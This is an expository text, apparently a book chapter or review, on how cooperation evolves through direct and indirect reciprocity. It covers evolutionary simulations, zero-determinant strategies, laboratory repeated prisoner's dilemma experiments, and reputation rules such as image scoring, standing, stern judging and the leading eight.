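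Defectors then drive out the unconditional cooperators and, if few reciprocators are left, everyone else too. Cooperation returns only when enough reciprocators appear at about the same time. According to Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, cooperation in simulations usually collapses repeatedly, and long periods of defection follow.

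Boyd and Lorberbaum assumed flawless play. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation eventually arises, so two strategies that respond differently to any situation no longer earn exactly the same. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can therefore make a strategy evolutionarily stable, though not necessarily a cooperative one. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied very simple strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. They found three kinds of outcome. Either everyone always defects, or everyone plays grim trigger, which mistakes soon turn into defection, or the population settles into a cooperative mixture. Most players in the mixture use a strategy called Forgiver, answering a defection with one defection and then trying to cooperate again.

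### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player who remembers only one round can fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, no matter what the partner does. Such strategies are called zero-determinant, after the matrix algebra that Press and Dyson used.

Suppose Ann wants her gain over mutual defection to be three times Ben's. With the usual payoffs, she can use these probabilities:

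| Previous round | Ann's chance of cooperating now | Change from her last move | Ann's payoff − 3 × Ben's payoff + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is Ann's chance of cooperating now, minus 1 if she cooperated last time and minus 0 if she defected. Her cooperation can't keep rising or falling for ever, so over a long game these changes average zero. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it averages zero as well. If π_A and π_B are the average payoffs, then π_A − 3π_B + 2 = 0, which is the same as

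π_A − 1 = 3(π_B − 1)

Ben can still choose how much he earns, but for every point he earns above 1, Ann earns three above 1. He does best by cooperating in every round, which gives him 1.91 points on average and Ann 3.73. Ann's kind of strategy is called extortionate.

A generous zero-determinant player takes the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. If Ann cooperates with probability 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 in the four situations above, the relation becomes

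3 − π_A = 2(3 − π_B)

Ben can't average more than 3, because Ann would then average more than 3 too, and their averages can't add up to more than 6. He can average 3 only if Ann does too.

The two relations also settle what happens when such players meet. These are the average payoffs of the player in each row:

| | Against a generous player | Against an extortionate player |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player** | 3 | 1.4 |
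| **Extortionate player** | 2.2 | 1 |

When an extortionate player meets a generous one, the extortionist earns 2.2 and the generous player 1.4. But generous players earn more against each other than extortionists earn against them, and they earn more against extortionists than extortionists earn against one another. In a large population whose members all meet, generous players therefore earn more than extortionists whatever the mix of the two.

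In a population of one extortionist and one generous player, the extortionist does better. If everyone plays everyone else and selection follows total payoff, a lone extortionist among generous players does worse than the others once the population is larger than three, and a lone generous player among extortionists does better than the others once it is larger than four. These thresholds are specific to this pair of strategies, but extortion generally loses its advantage in larger populations because extortionists increasingly have to play one another. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin described such a shift from extortion to generosity in 2013. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's collection of strategies to the 1980 field, the generous strategy in this pair came first and generous tit-for-tat came third. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through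 the ranking.

The calculations assume an endless game. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) find that a player can enforce fewer relations between the players' payoffs as the chance of another round falls. Tit-for-tat enforces equal payoffs only in an endless game, because in a game that can end, a partner can defect in what turns out to be the last round. They also prove that a longer memory doesn't let a player enforce more relations, since a strategy needs to track only the partner's last move and its own latest probability of cooperating.

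### Population size, memory and recognition

Many simulations assume that mutation introduces new strategies so rarely that the whole population nearly always plays the same one. In these simulations, cooperation usually evolves only when cooperators give up little relative to the benefit they provide. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that more frequent mutation helps cooperation evolve in donation games among 100 or 200 individuals.

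Nowak later modelled much larger populations. In each generation, individuals play a repeated game with a few randomly chosen partners. Each then has a small chance, often 1 per cent, of switching to a random new strategy. Otherwise, the individual picks someone else at random and is more likely to copy that person's strategy the more that person has earned.

In a donation game where helping costs about 95 per cent of the benefit, a population of 100 reached a median of 54 per cent of the highest possible payoff, while a population of 1,000 reached 97 per cent. Large populations kept cooperating at high levels until the cost reached 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

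Frequent mutation shortens the periods of defection in populations of any size, because groups of reciprocators arise sooner. In small populations, it also shortens the periods of cooperation. In large populations, it maintains many different reciprocal strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that allows defectors to invade.

The result depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak draws them from all possible strategies, with a bias towards those that cooperate almost always or almost never in a given situation. Without this bias, few of the games reached the highest payoff. Having one individual in a hundred adopt a random strategy each generation seems to me a better description of people trying out new behaviour than of genetic mutation, which usually makes smaller changes. Nowak also assumes very rare mistakes, an endless game in most simulations, and selection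 strong enough for payoff differences to matter but weak enough for chance to play a role.

Remembering one round was enough for cooperation in Nowak's prisoner's dilemmas. Remembering two helped only in the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of what their partner does. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found that longer memory helped more widely, under almost the opposite assumptions. In their model, people play donation games with their neighbours in a network, payoffs only weakly affect whom they copy, and new strategies are very rare.

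Sun and colleagues calculate how large b/c must be before individuals cooperate more than half the time. On a network where the threshold is 10 in a one-shot game, it falls to 3.4 in an endless game without mistakes if players can react only to their partner's last move, and to about 1.9 if they can also take their own last move into account. Remembering further back lowers it again. If the game is likely to end soon, though, a long memory helps little because there are few moves to remember.

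Mistakes remove much of the benefit of repetition. With strategies that react only to the partner's last move and never randomise, any error rate above zero returns the threshold to its one-shot level. Tit-for-tat is one of these strategies, and mistakes reduce its players to cooperating half the time. When players can randomise, the benefit shrinks more gradually as the error rate rises.

In the simplest evolutionary models, each individual has a single probability of cooperating, whoever the opponent is, and cooperation dies out. Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, let this probability depend on the opponent, and high levels of cooperation evolved without relatives, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. The model requires individuals to recognise their opponents consistently over multiple encounters.

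In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov described a donation game in which the benefit is twice the cost. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 0, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets −10. If each individual has a single probability of cooperating with everyone, populations in the model collapse into defection within about 500 generations. If the probability can differ by opponent, individuals might cooperate with members of their own group and a second group but defect against a third.

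If many others cooperate with an individual, it leaves many descendants, who belong to the same group. If those descendants cooperate with one another, the population reaches a cooperative plateau. If they don't, it eventually collapses. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a university press release, shows one simulated population that settles into near-total cooperation and another that falls into selfishness, and calls cooperative communities "remarkably resilient". Morozov told Nautilus that even cooperative plateaus end when a new mutant outcompetes the dominant group, which leads to a chaotic transition.

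Morozov describes the mechanism as closer to favouring certain groups than to direct reciprocity. A player's choice can depend on the partner's group, even if the partner has never helped or harmed that player. If the members of a group inherit a tendency to cooperate with one another, the benefits go mainly to others who share it. The same happens when relatives help each other, although players in this model don't have to know who their relatives are.

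## What people do in repeated games played for money

In the evolutionary models, payoffs determine which strategies become common. Laboratory participants instead choose their own moves and earn money. An experimenter can change δ or the payoffs and see whether people respond as the theory of repeated games predicts.

### A game with no known last round

A laboratory session has to end, but backward induction undermines cooperation when players know which round is the last. Experimenters therefore use random termination. After each round, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100. If the continuation probability δ is 0.75, the same two players play another round when the number is 75 or lower, and otherwise their game ends. Participants know δ and usually earn money for their points in every round. When a game ends, they get a new partner and start another repeated game, often dozens of times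 in one session.

Most participants seem to understand the procedure. When Pedro Dal Bó asked some of them in 2005 how many rounds they expected at δ = 0.75, 56 per cent gave the exact answer, 4, and the average guess was 3.81. But nobody believes a session could last a year, so the chance of another round that participants have in mind can't quite match the stated δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore trust comparisons between treatments (versions of an experiment with different payoffs or a different δ) more than analyses that rely on the exact value of δ.

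Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random termination in 1978, in *Equilibrium Behavior and Repeated Play of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the first round, 19 per cent of their participants cooperated when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.105. When δ was 0.895, games lasted between nine and ten rounds on average, but still only 36 per cent cooperated in the first round.

Roth and Murnighan told participants that they were playing a programmed opponent, but not which strategy it used. The opponent was really an experimenter playing tit-for-tat, as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) point out in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Roth and Murnighan also gave a prize to the best player instead of paying people in proportion to their points. A player could win the prize only by outscoring everyone else, and a gamble can make that more likely even if it lowers the player's expected score. A threshold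 calculated from the points therefore may not describe the best way to play for someone who wanted the money.

*Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Murnighan and Roth, 1983) was a follow-up that used twelve payoff tables and two opponent strategies. First-round cooperation rose from 18 to 37 per cent as δ, the probability of another round, went from 0.105 to 0.5, then fell to 29 per cent at 0.895. In 1995 Roth still called the results "equivocal".

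In both experiments, participants played only one repeated game per treatment. Later experimenters let people play many repeated games under the same conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 such papers, with 32 treatments, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They fitted a statistical model to the data and used it to calculate how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

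| First-round cooperation (per cent) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 experiment | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| 1983 experiment | 18 | 37 | 29 |
| Pooled data, first repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Pooled data, seventh repeated game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Pooled data, fifteenth repeated game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a participant's first repeated game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth. Roth and Murnighan found an effect of only 17 points in 1978, close to the first-game effect, probably because their participants had little practice. With experience, participants cooperate more when the game is likely to continue and less when it is likely to end soon.

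The data for the fifteenth game include only 1,030 of the participants, so the last row covers fewer treatments than the others. Two thirds of all the choices come from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-authored, but their main results also hold in other researchers' data.

### Which games people cooperate in

In the seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was above the grim-trigger threshold, compared with 14 per cent when it was below. Passing the threshold seems to be necessary for high cooperation, but three of the treatments in the pooled data show that it is not sufficient. The gains and losses in the table are multiples of R − P, the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

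| δ | Gain from defecting on a cooperator | Loss from cooperating with a defector | Grim-trigger threshold | Basin of attraction of defection | First-round cooperation, seventh game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.875 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | about a third |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5% at most |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in all three, by a wide margin. The basin of attraction (how confident a player must be that the partner is playing grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile) ranks them correctly because it depends on what a cooperator loses to a defector. The last two rows cover only 20 participants each, but the pattern holds across the pooled data.

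When the basin is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games, even if cooperation is an equilibrium. Below one half, a basin that is smaller by 0.1 goes with about 11 percentage points more first-round cooperation by the fifteenth game. But a basin only slightly below one half doesn't guarantee that most people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette also tested a second predictor, how far δ exceeds the threshold for risk dominance. The two measures are so closely correlated in the existing treatments that the data can't show which predicts better.

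Participants also seem to learn how likely others are to cooperate. Someone whose previous partner cooperated in the first round is 12 percentage points more likely to do the same with the next partner, who is usually a different person. Participants are also about 6 points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous game lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. When a game is close to the point where cooperation starts to pay, a few early partners could therefore determine whether a participant ends up cooperating or defecting.

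### Games with a known last round

In 2005, Dal Bó found significantly less cooperation in games with a known number of rounds than in randomly ending games of the same expected length. But people still cooperate a lot in games with a known end, contrary to the prediction of backward induction, and earlier studies disagreed about whether they cooperate less as they gain experience.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one, in which participants played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds each. In the version most favourable to cooperation, with eight rounds and a small temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent with practice. Cooperation in the last round became rarer. Early in the session, cooperation in the eight-round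 games dropped sharply after round six. Later in the session, it dropped sharply after round four or five.

Most participants learned to play what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 7 cooperates through round 6 as long as the partner does, and defects from round 7 on. The best reply to this strategy is to start defecting in round 6, the best reply to that is to start in round 5, and so on. Players who adjust this way work slowly through the steps of backward induction.

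Beginners often defect early and then go back to cooperating. As they learn threshold strategies, they stop defecting early in this way, so average cooperation can rise even while the last cooperative round moves earlier. This explains why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. A study with few repetitions may mostly record people learning not to defect too soon.

Embrey and colleagues also used games with a known end to test a common explanation for why people cooperate more in longer games, that they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. They compared a four-round game with mild payoffs and an eight-round game with harsher ones, chosen so that the basin of attraction was about 0.4 in both. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in each, with no significant difference. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is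 more to gain from it.

In simulations based on how individual participants learned, cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that a good deal remained after many more games. Mao and colleagues (2017) followed players for 20 days instead of an hour or two, and cooperation still held until the last few rounds.

### Which strategies people use

A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history, but an experimenter sees only the histories that happen. If two people cooperate in every round, each could be playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation.

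Dal Bó and Fréchette developed a widely used method for estimating which strategies people use. Researchers list candidate strategies and assume that each participant uses one of them throughout, with occasional mistakes. They then find the share of participants using each strategy and the error rate that together make the observed moves most likely.

Suppose a participant's moves match grim trigger in 19 of 20 rounds and tit-for-tat in 16, and people depart from their strategy 5 per cent of the time. Those moves are then 19³, or nearly 7,000, times as likely under grim trigger as under tit-for-tat. Combining many games helps, because one game in which the partner defects can show how the participant would have responded to defection in all the others.

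The method gave results consistent with the true shares when researchers applied it to simulated players, and its estimates agreed with the strategies that participants in another experiment specified themselves. Its main weakness is that if researchers leave a popular strategy off the list, the method counts that strategy's users under the most similar listed strategy.

In 15 of the 17 treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette compared, most participants played one of three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The share playing each strategy changes with the payoffs. In an experiment with δ = 0.75, an estimated 66 per cent of participants always defected and 23 per cent played tit-for-tat when the temptation to defect was large. When the temptation was small, an estimated 55 per cent played tit-for-tat and none always defected.

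Win-stay, lose-shift does well in evolutionary simulations, but it never accounts for a sizeable share of players. Few people cooperate unconditionally, so most cooperators punish defection, as the theory of direct reciprocity requires. But the popularity of tit-for-tat doesn't fit the stricter requirement of subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a patient player would often do better to overlook a single defection than to retaliate.

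### When moves go wrong

In most of these experiments, players see what their partner chose. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 participants play donation games in which the computer sometimes reversed a move. In the main treatments it reversed each move with probability 1/8, and δ was 7/8. Participants knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move. They saw their partner's final move, but not the move their partner had intended.

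The benefit of cooperating was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the treatment. At 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32 per cent of the time. In the other three treatments, where cooperative equilibria exist, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time.

Noise also made participants more likely to cooperate in the round after a partner's first defection, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency. Participants did so 63 to 77 per cent of the time in these three treatments, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. Forgiveness, the researchers' term for returning to cooperation after punishing, also became somewhat more common, at 18 to 33 per cent compared with 6 to 28 per cent.

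The most popular cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, a version of it that punishes twice, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections before defecting permanently. With noise, about 65 per cent of participants used strategies that depend on more than the previous round, compared with 28 per cent without it. Dal Bó and Fréchette find the same shift in other experiments. On average across studies, 51 per cent of participants use the more complex lenient and forgiving strategies when information about the partner's choices is imperfect, and 15 per cent do when it is perfect.

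Most evolutionary simulations let players remember only one round, and they lead to a different prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues chose the payoffs so that win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium when the benefit was four times the cost, but few participants played it. They suspected that most people would find it odd to cooperate right after both players had defected. Participants instead dealt with mistakes by waiting for more evidence, which requires remembering more than one round.

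The noise also weakened the link between risk dominance and cooperation. Of the four benefit-to-cost ratios, only 2.5 and 4 make tit-for-tat risk dominant over permanent defection, but cooperation rose most between 1.5 and 2.

### Mistakes and preferences

People might cooperate in these games because they expect to profit later, because they care about the partner's earnings, or because they misjudge what pays. Several of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette review support the first explanation. Reuben and Suetens had participants make one choice to apply if the current round was the last and another if it wasn't. Participants cooperated more when the round wasn't the last, and few cooperated in the last round even with a partner who was cooperating.

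In another experiment, Dreber and colleagues also had participants play a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. People who gave more also cooperated more in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but giving was unrelated to cooperation in games where it could be. Preferences for other people's welfare therefore seem to matter most when there is no selfish reason to cooperate.

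Mistakes are harder to detect, because almost any move is a good reply to some belief about the partner. Duffy and colleagues removed this ambiguity by telling participants they were playing against a computer that used grim trigger. Participants had to pass a quiz on the computer's rule, and before each choice the screen showed what the computer was about to do. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, so the threshold for δ was exactly one half. To earn as much as possible, a participant should always cooperate when δ is above one half and always defect when it is below.

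Each participant played 24 repeated games with six different values of δ. The first two groups faced values up to 0.7, and a third group, recruited later, faced values up to 0.85.

| Share of participants (per cent) | 100 students | 149 online workers | 101 students, higher δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.1 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| Cooperated in the first round at the highest δ | 76 | 74 | 78 |
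| Cooperated after defecting in the same game, at least once | 52 | 54 | 60 |
| Did so in at least 3 of 13 games | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| Made only optimal choices | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The standard in the last row is strict. Someone in the first two groups who made mistakes in just 5 per cent of choices would get all 48 right only about one time in twelve. But about 90 per cent of people in those groups made at least seven suboptimal choices.

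Cooperating after defecting is the clearest mistake, because the computer will never cooperate again and the participant loses 15 points each time. Participants made this mistake less often as they gained experience, but never stopped entirely.

Many students also tried to guess when a game would end. They cooperated for several rounds and then defected, hoping that round would be the last, although the chance of another round never changed. In a game with δ = 0.85, one student cooperated for five rounds and then defected. The game lasted 15 rounds, and the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that steady cooperation would have earned. Among the students with higher δ, 86 per cent would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game.

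These participants cooperated too much when δ was low and too little when it was high. Concern for a partner doesn't explain this pattern, because it would raise cooperation at every δ and these participants had no human partner. Duffy and colleagues explain it with a model in which people judge the payoffs imprecisely and fall back on habits from outside the laboratory. In line with the model, participants who did better on a test of reflective reasoning made fewer mistakes and earned more.

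Some cooperation below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of generosity. Between 10 and 26 per cent of people cooperated with a machine at δ = 0.1, and the pooled data predict about 20 per cent among experienced players with human partners at a similar δ. The comparison is inexact because the payoffs differ and Duffy and colleagues kept changing δ, which may have caused extra confusion. The students' first-round cooperation with the machine also rose from 10 to 76 per cent between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.7, whereas Duffy and colleagues calculate from the pooled estimates that it would rise from 16 to 63 per cent among people who have played 25 games with one another. Uncertainty about human partners may account for part of that difference.

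Mistakes also matter when both players are human, because one person's slip can provoke the other's retaliation. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) first gave 256 participants 25 problems in which they divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. They then scored how consistent each person's choices were with maximising some utility function. Without telling the participants, they divided each session into four groups by this score, and had everyone play 30 repeated games within their group.

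The conditions were very favourable to cooperation. With δ = 0.75 and payoffs of 50, 48, 25 and 12, a player who defected on a cooperator gained 2 points at once but could lose 23 in every later round. The most consistent quarter of players and everyone else cooperated about equally often in the first round of the session, but by the last games the most consistent quarter cooperated nearly 80 per cent of the time and the others about 50 per cent.

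Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues then estimated which strategy each participant used and distinguished two kinds of error. An execution error is a move that differs from what the player's strategy prescribes at that moment. A tracking error is losing track of whether the strategy currently calls for cooperation or punishment. In the second half of the session, the estimated rate of execution errors was 2.4 per cent in the most consistent group and 8.5 per cent among the others. At these rates, two players from the most consistent group have an 82 per cent chance of getting through a four-round game without an execution error, compared with 49 per cent for two of the other players.

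They conclude that consistency helps cooperation mainly by improving execution, while intelligence helps people keep track. The division is not as clean in their own estimates, because the most consistent group also made about half as many tracking errors in the second half (1.8 per cent compared with 3.8). The groups also differed from the start and played only among themselves, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from people's own consistency and how much from having consistent partners.

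The estimates also depend on a list of only four strategies. A participant who cooperates for five rounds and then defects, guessing that the game is about to end, fits none of the four, so the method is likely to count the defection as an execution error. Duffy and colleagues raise this problem with earlier research that treated defection right after mutual cooperation as a slip. Such a defection is still a poor choice against a computer that the player knows is using grim trigger, but the player may have made it on purpose.

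## How reputation rewards people who help strangers

When people help strangers they will probably never see again, any return has to come through indirect reciprocity. The biologist Richard Alexander built an account of human morality on this mechanism in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987).

### The chance of having a known reputation

Most models use a donation game that randomly pairs a donor with a recipient from a large population. Only the donor chooses whether to help, and the two never meet again. Everyone acts as donor and as recipient about equally often.

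Suppose some players are defectors, who never help, and the rest are discriminators, who help everyone except people they know to be defectors. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. The table shows a player's average payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient, with the values for b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2 in brackets.

| | With a discriminator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|
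| **Discriminator** | b − c (2) | −(1 − q)c (−0.5) |
| **Defector** | (1 − q)b (1.5) | 0 (0) |

When nearly everyone is a discriminator, a defector earns less than the others if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b

In the euro example, helping a stranger therefore pays if the next donor has more than a one-in-three chance of knowing about it. Nowak listed this condition in 2006 among his "five rules for the evolution of cooperation". *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* has the same payoff table for prisoner's dilemmas in general.

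The condition has the same form as δ > c/b, the condition for direct reciprocity, because the two games have the same payoff table. In a repeated game, a permanent defector gets b from a grim-trigger player only in the first round, which is a share 1 − δ of the average number of rounds. With changing partners, a defector gets b only from the share 1 − q of discriminators who don't know its reputation. If we divide the totals from the repeated game by the average number of rounds, we get the table above with δ in place of q.

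Discriminators therefore have the same difficulty getting started as reciprocators. They earn more than defectors only if their share of the population is above (1 − q)c / (q(b − c)). With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 50 per cent when q is 0.5 and about 6 per cent when q is 0.9.

The two conditions combine if players also care less about later payoffs. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates players who learn from their own rewards and value the next reward at γ times the present one. Discriminating is stable in this model if γq > c/b. In the euro example, γ must therefore be above 2/3 if half of all donors know a player's reputation. The simulated players always refused recipients with a bad reputation and only had to learn whether to help the others.

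### One model for both kinds of reciprocity

Schmid, Hilbe and Nowak (2021) put direct and indirect reciprocity into a single model. In each round, two randomly chosen players out of n each decide whether to help the other. Every player privately rates each of the others as good or bad, helps those with a good rating, and updates the rating after each encounter. With probability λ, a player also updates a rating after watching the rated player interact with someone else. If λ is 0, the players use only direct reciprocity, and if λ is 1, they give everything they observe the same weight. They misread other people's encounters with probability ε, but never their own.

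Let δ be the chance that two players who have just met will meet again. Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation if δ is at least c/b, as before. Indirect reciprocity can do so if

δ ≥ c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c))

For 50 players with b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Share of encounters that observers misread (ε) | Lowest δ for direct reciprocity | Lowest δ for indirect reciprocity |
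|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.079 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | none |

With accurate information, a one-in-99 chance of meeting the same person again is enough to sustain cooperation, because the other 48 players have also seen what happened. At that threshold, a player will have an average of 0.5 more encounters with all the others combined, which is equivalent to a one-in-three chance of playing again with anybody. The threshold is still c/b, but it now applies to the chance of meeting anyone who saw what happened.

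Indirect reciprocity loses its advantage when ε is above (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third here. This threshold assumes that players never misread their own encounters. If they misread their own and other people's encounters equally often, indirect reciprocity works wherever direct reciprocity does. Schmid and colleagues also prove that mixing the two, with λ between 0 and 1, cannot sustain cooperation where neither does so alone.

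### The flaw in image scoring

The simple payoff table assumes that only defectors get a bad reputation. But discriminators also refuse to help defectors, and people who hear only about the refusal can't tell a discriminator from a defector.

In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 model of image scoring, a player's score rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal. Discriminators help recipients whose score is high enough. The players use only first-order information, meaning they judge a donor by whether the donor helped and ignore the recipient's reputation, so discriminators lower their own score even when they refuse someone with a low score.

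If only the most recent action counts, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector saves c but gets a bad score. With a share x of discriminators in the population, a player with a bad score loses an average of qxb at the next turn as recipient. When nearly everyone discriminates, x is close to 1 and this loss exceeds c if q > c/b. The condition that makes it worthwhile to help good people therefore makes it worthwhile to help defectors too.

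If nobody ever made a mistake, everyone in a population of discriminators would have a good score, and they would never refuse anyone. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), among others, found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once players make mistakes. Unconditional helpers then earn more than discriminators and become more common.

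Unconditional helpers spread more slowly as x, the share of discriminators, falls, because fewer donors then base their help on scores. Their growth stops at x = c/(qb), where helping and refusing give the same payoff. In the euro example, discriminators make up one third of the population at this point if donors know every score. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, find a stable mixture of this kind between discriminators and unconditional helpers. But at x = c/(qb), defectors also earn as much as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance.

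Schmid and colleagues found a rule that strikes the same balance within each player. A player who uses their "generous scoring" always rates helpers as good, and rates a refuser as good with a fixed probability. In an endless game without misreadings, that probability is 1 − c/b, the same as for generous tit-for-tat. In the euro example, a refusal then saves 1 euro but has a one-in-three chance of costing the refuser 3 euros. Nobody can gain by switching from generous scoring to another rule, however complex, although theorists had doubted that first-order information could sustain cooperation at all. Nobody loses by switching either. A permanent defector among generous scorers earns 2 euros per round, the same as they do, so the rule is open to the same neutral drift as tit-for-tat.

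Letting donors choose whom to help removes the flaw more directly. In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), a donor can help anyone in the group or nobody, so a discriminator can refuse a defector and keep a good score by helping someone else. Cooperation came close to its maximum, while image scoring with random pairs produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

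The flaw also makes it hard for image scorers to become established. Suppose the game is endless, b = 3, c = 1, and reciprocators forgive a third of all refusals. Direct reciprocators can tell each other from defectors by experience, and they earn more than defectors once they make up a quarter of a large population. Image scorers keep losing their good reputation by refusing defectors. By Schmid and colleagues' equations, scorers who make up a quarter of the population rate one another as good only 60 per cent of the time, and they earn more than defectors only once they make up half of it. In simulations of long games, direct reciprocity was accordingly more successful at sustaining cooperation, even when nobody misread anything. Indirect reciprocity did better when players had only a few encounters.

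### Standing and the leading eight

The obvious remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging a refusal, which requires second-order information. The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in 1986. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everybody starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost good standing does not harm the refuser's own standing.

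Michihiro Kandori reached a similar idea in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), which extended the theory of repeated games to communities whose members keep changing partners. He showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if each member carries a label that depends on past conduct, and if others can punish people with a bad label without getting one themselves. Some biologists have named a strict rule after him, though most now call it stern judging. In *Stern-Judging* (2006), Pacheco, Santos and Chalub found that this rule emerged in a model where selection acted on groups as well as on individuals.

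These are the reputations that a donor gets under three assessment rules:

| The donor | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

The effect on payoffs is easy to work out if the whole community shares one record of reputations. Suppose nearly everyone discriminates, 5 per cent of attempts to help fail, donors can't see the record 10 per cent of the time, and only the latest action counts. With b = 3 and c = 1, players earn these averages from one turn in each role:

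| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 1.31 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| **Rare unconditional helper** | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| **Rare defector** | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Image scoring, simple standing and stern judging all keep out defectors, but image scoring can't keep out unconditional helpers. Under image scoring, discriminators have a bad reputation about a third of the time, because each failed attempt to help can start a chain of refusals. Under simple standing, discriminators get a bad reputation only through their own mistakes. They then earn only 0.04 more than unconditional helpers, who have few people with bad reputations to waste money on. The gap is wider under stern judging because helping someone with a bad reputation damages the helper's own.

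In the mid-2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule for judging a donor by whether the donor helped, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. That makes eight situations, each of which can lead to a good or a bad reputation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A player's decision to help can depend on both players' reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to act. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight, known as the "leading eight", sustained a high level of cooperation and were evolutionarily stable.

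The leading eight rules agree on five situations. Anyone who helps a good recipient becomes good and anyone who refuses one becomes bad, whatever the donor's previous reputation, which covers four of the five. In the fifth, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ only in how people judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. Two possible verdicts in each of these three cases give eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that don't depend on the donor's own reputation.

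*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since identified mathematically all the rules that are stable when players make mistakes but share the same information. These rules include the leading eight.

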